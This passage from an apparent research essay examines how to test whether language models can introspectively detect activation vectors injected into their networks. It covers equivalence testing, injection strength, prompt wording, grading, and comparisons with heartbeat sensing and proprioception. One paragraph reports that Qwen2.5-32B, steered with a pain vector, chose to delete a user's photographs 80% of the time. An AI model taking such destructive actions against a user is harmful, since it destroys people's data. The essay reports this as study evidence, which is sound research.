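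To show that a model can't detect injections, researchers need an equivalence test, which requires deciding beforehand which effects are too small to matter. They might count any d′ between −0.2 and 0.2 as negligible, since an observer with a d′ of 0.2 and a neutral criterion is right only 54% of the time. They then run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that d′ is 0.2 or more and the other of the hypothesis that it is −0.2 or less. The effect is negligible by their definition if both tests reject at the 5% level, or equivalently if the 90% confidence interval for d′ lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

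A model might say yes on 110 of 500 injected trials and 105 of 500 sham trials. Its d′ would be 0.03, with a 90% interval from −0.11 to 0.18, so it would pass. If it said yes on 22 of 100 injected trials and 21 of 100 sham trials, d′ would be the same, but the interval would run from −0.29 to 0.36, which is too wide to exclude an effect large enough to matter.

A model whose answers never vary will pass this test, even if it is sensitive and its answers are constant only because its criterion is very strict. In the pain study, all 17,640 of Qwen2.5-32B's main reports were that nothing had changed. Ferrara gave the two smaller models further tests, including a choice between two emotions with no option to answer "nothing", and their choices still didn't move towards pain. Ferrara did not run those tests on Qwen2.5-32B, so less is known about its sensitivity.

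### Strength, wording and scoring

Researchers should test a range of injection strengths. If a model detects injections, it should answer "yes" more often as they get stronger, but very strong injections damage its ability to answer anything. Fornasiere and colleagues set the lower limit for each model just below the strength at which its choices began to change, and the upper limit where it could still answer at least 95% of the simple questions correctly. Murphy similarly suggests finding out in how many situations people can feel their heartbeats, for example after exercise.

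The pain study shows that a strong vector can produce false signs of introspection. When Ferrara kept the strongest vector active during the question and the answer, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself. But the same altered model named pain 38.3% of the time when Ferrara asked about the tone of a neutral passage by someone else, so the vector was making Llama talk about pain whatever the question was. Without that control, the self-reports would have looked like introspection. At about the strength that earlier researchers had used to change models' behaviour, Llama never named pain when asked about its own state.

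The wording of the question can matter as much as the injection. In the ten-word task of Zou and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" on 97% of trials without an injection when the labels were the letters A to J in order, but on only 13% when they were digits in shuffled order. A study that used only one set of labels could have reported very few false alarms or very many, depending on the set. Fornasiere and colleagues used 20 versions of each prompt, which is a sensible number. Researchers who want to find the wording that works best should choose it on one set of concepts and report the results for another, because otherwise they may pick a wording that did well by chance.

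Researchers should check the scoring by hand, as the faulty scorer in Cacioli's study showed. This check matters most when false alarms are rare, because d′ then depends heavily on how a few sham trials are graded. The checkers shouldn't know which trials had an injection. Researchers should then count grading errors separately for injected and sham trials, since injected answers are often stranger and harder to grade. Taking the answer from the probabilities of the first word avoids using a grader, but it can hide that the model would have written nonsense.

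### Natural states and other tasks

A model may be able to report injected states but not those that arise in ordinary use, or the reverse. Tang, Kim and colleagues tested both in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026). They trained small models to report single numbers from inside their own networks, such as the activation of one neuron for a particular word. They compared the reports with the natural values in new texts, and with values they had substituted at random without changing the text.

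| Reports natural values correctly | Reports substituted values correctly | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model infers the value from something else that goes with it |
| No | Yes | The model detects an anomaly, but can't read the ordinary signal |
| Yes | Yes | The report depends on the value itself |

After ordinary training, the models reported natural values well, but for many neurons, especially in late layers, they reported substituted values no better than chance. A test with natural values alone would have missed this. When Tang and colleagues included substituted values in the training, the models became much better at reporting them and generally did slightly better on natural ones too. The advantage was larger for unfamiliar kinds of text, as expected if these models relied less on clues that merely correlated with the value. This is good evidence that a report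 can depend on a particular internal number, though Tang and colleagues don't claim that the models represent that number as a state of their own.

Atkinson and colleagues look for a shared cause more directly, by testing whether a report and the behaviour it describes depend on the same parts of the network. In their experiment, models that described their preferences faithfully tended to represent those preferences in the same parts of the network that seemed to produce the report. The method doesn't require anyone to judge whether a report is true, but so far it can only distinguish groups of models, not show whether an individual model's report is grounded.

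Success on one task should also correlate with success on others that supposedly measure the same ability. Heartbeat counting and heartbeat detection largely fail this check. For language models, researchers could test whether the concepts a model detects best in the yes-or-no task are also the ones it locates best in a forced choice. Comparing a few hundred concepts in one model is more practical than comparing models, because with eight models even a correlation of 0.70 wouldn't be significant. Low agreement wouldn't necessarily mean that the tasks measure different abilities, however, because Olmo's bias against answering yes would reduce agreement even if both tasks drew on the same information.

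### Would the model use the information unprompted?

All the tests so far specify what the model should look for, so they don't measure the equivalent of what Murphy calls propensity in people.

Ferrara's OWMI study tried to measure this by asking models to reflect on a task, with prompts that did not mention any change. The 1,344 trials produced no usable comparison because the models mostly discussed the task itself, and a search for suspicious words flagged sham trials as often as altered ones.

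A choice would be easier to score than free text. Researchers could give the model ordinary tasks and let it give up a few points to discard an answer and start again, without mentioning injections. They would then compare how often it starts again after an injection, a matched random change and a sham injection. They would also show the same answers to an observer with the same option. If the observer discards the same answers, the model may only have noticed that its answers looked bad.

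A change in behaviour alone doesn't show introspection. In the pain study, Ferrara offered Qwen2.5-32B a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs 80% of the time with the pain vector and 29% of the time with a sadness vector. The injected state influenced the model's choice, although the model never reported that state. This could have happened without the model registering anything about its own state, much as a tired person may become irritable without noticing their tiredness. Discarding an answer would be better evidence, provided that injections don't simply make the model more likely to choose any unusual option.

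### Where the comparison with bodies fails

Language models are easier to study than people in one respect. Researchers can run a model twice on the same text and change only one vector, but they can't rerun a person's trial with a heartbeat removed. The nearest equivalent in heartbeat research is the pacemaker experiment. Researchers can also make identical copies of a model, which don't get tired or remember earlier trials.

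A weakness of this control is that injected states may be unlike natural ones. In Rubin and colleagues' main setting, the added vector was four times as large as the typical activations. A pacemaker set to 110 beats a minute produces a heart rate that the patient has probably had many times before, but ordinary text may never produce such a large change in a model's activations. Tang and colleagues' results show that reports of natural and substituted values can differ in accuracy, so success with injected states doesn't show that a model can report ordinary ones.

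Running 500 trials on one model is more like testing one person 500 times than testing 500 people, and testing more copies of that model doesn't add subjects. Different models aren't independent subjects either, because companies train them on much of the same text and often build new versions from old ones. The hierarchical version of meta-d′ assumes that individuals come from a common population, but it is unclear what that population would be for, say, eight models chosen because they were available. Many questions in heartbeat research are about differences between people, such as whether anxious people feel their hearts more accurately, and have no obvious counterpart in research on models.

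Training can push what models say about themselves in opposite directions. The training text contains many examples of people describing their inner lives, but later training often teaches models to deny having feelings. Ferrara could test whether such denials were hiding an ability, because the researchers who found the pain vector had also trained an add-on for Qwen2.5-7B to remove them. With the add-on and one of the wordings, the model stopped saying that nothing had changed and instead reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials. But it gave the same answer on sham trials, and it still didn't name pain. Removing the denial had changed the model's usual answer without making it more accurate. Researchers can't run this kind of test on people, who also learn from others how to talk about their feelings.

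The deepest difference between interoception and introspection may be that only interoception is a sense. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, takes this view from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker and supports it with several arguments. Introspection has no organ separate from the brain. Mental states may also depend partly on a person's awareness of them, whereas a heartbeat is the same whether or not anybody feels it. People can often answer questions about their minds by considering the world, as when someone looks at the sky to tell whether they believe it will rain. Nobody can check a report about a mental state against an independent record.

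Geiping suggests studying an equivalent of proprioception instead. Proprioception is the sense of the position and movement of one's own body. It has its own receptors, including some that register how far a muscle has stretched, and other people can see whether an arm really is where its owner says it is. For language models, Geiping proposes three criteria:

- The state exists independently of the report, and an observer with full access to the network can check it.
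- The state isn't visible in the text the model writes.
- When the state changes naturally, the report changes too, even if the text stays the same.

The main example comes from mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert the router had ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". A layer can have up to 256 experts, so guessing rarely works. The models learned to answer many but not all of these questions, and could still do so in conversations longer than those in training.

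It is less clear that they meet the last criterion. The choice of expert depends partly on the word itself, so a model could learn which expert usually goes with "cat". To discourage this, Geiping gave less weight in training to answers that a simple lookup table could supply. The most direct test uses near ties, in which tiny rounding errors can change the router's choice even when the text is identical. The models usually named one of the two tied experts, but they could only guess which one the router had chosen. When Geiping changed the routing artificially, the models were less accurate than with normal routing but mostly stayed above chance, except when a random expert replaced the top one. The reports therefore seem to depend partly on the actual routing, but the models can't detect the smallest natural changes.

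Geiping's distinction limits what injection experiments can show. An injected vector exists whether or not the model reports it, and researchers have a record of it, so two of the objections to treating introspection as a sense don't apply here. In this respect, detecting an injection is more like feeling a heartbeat or knowing the position of one's arm than knowing what one believes. So a model might pass every comparison in the design above and still be unable to say why it chose one answer over another.
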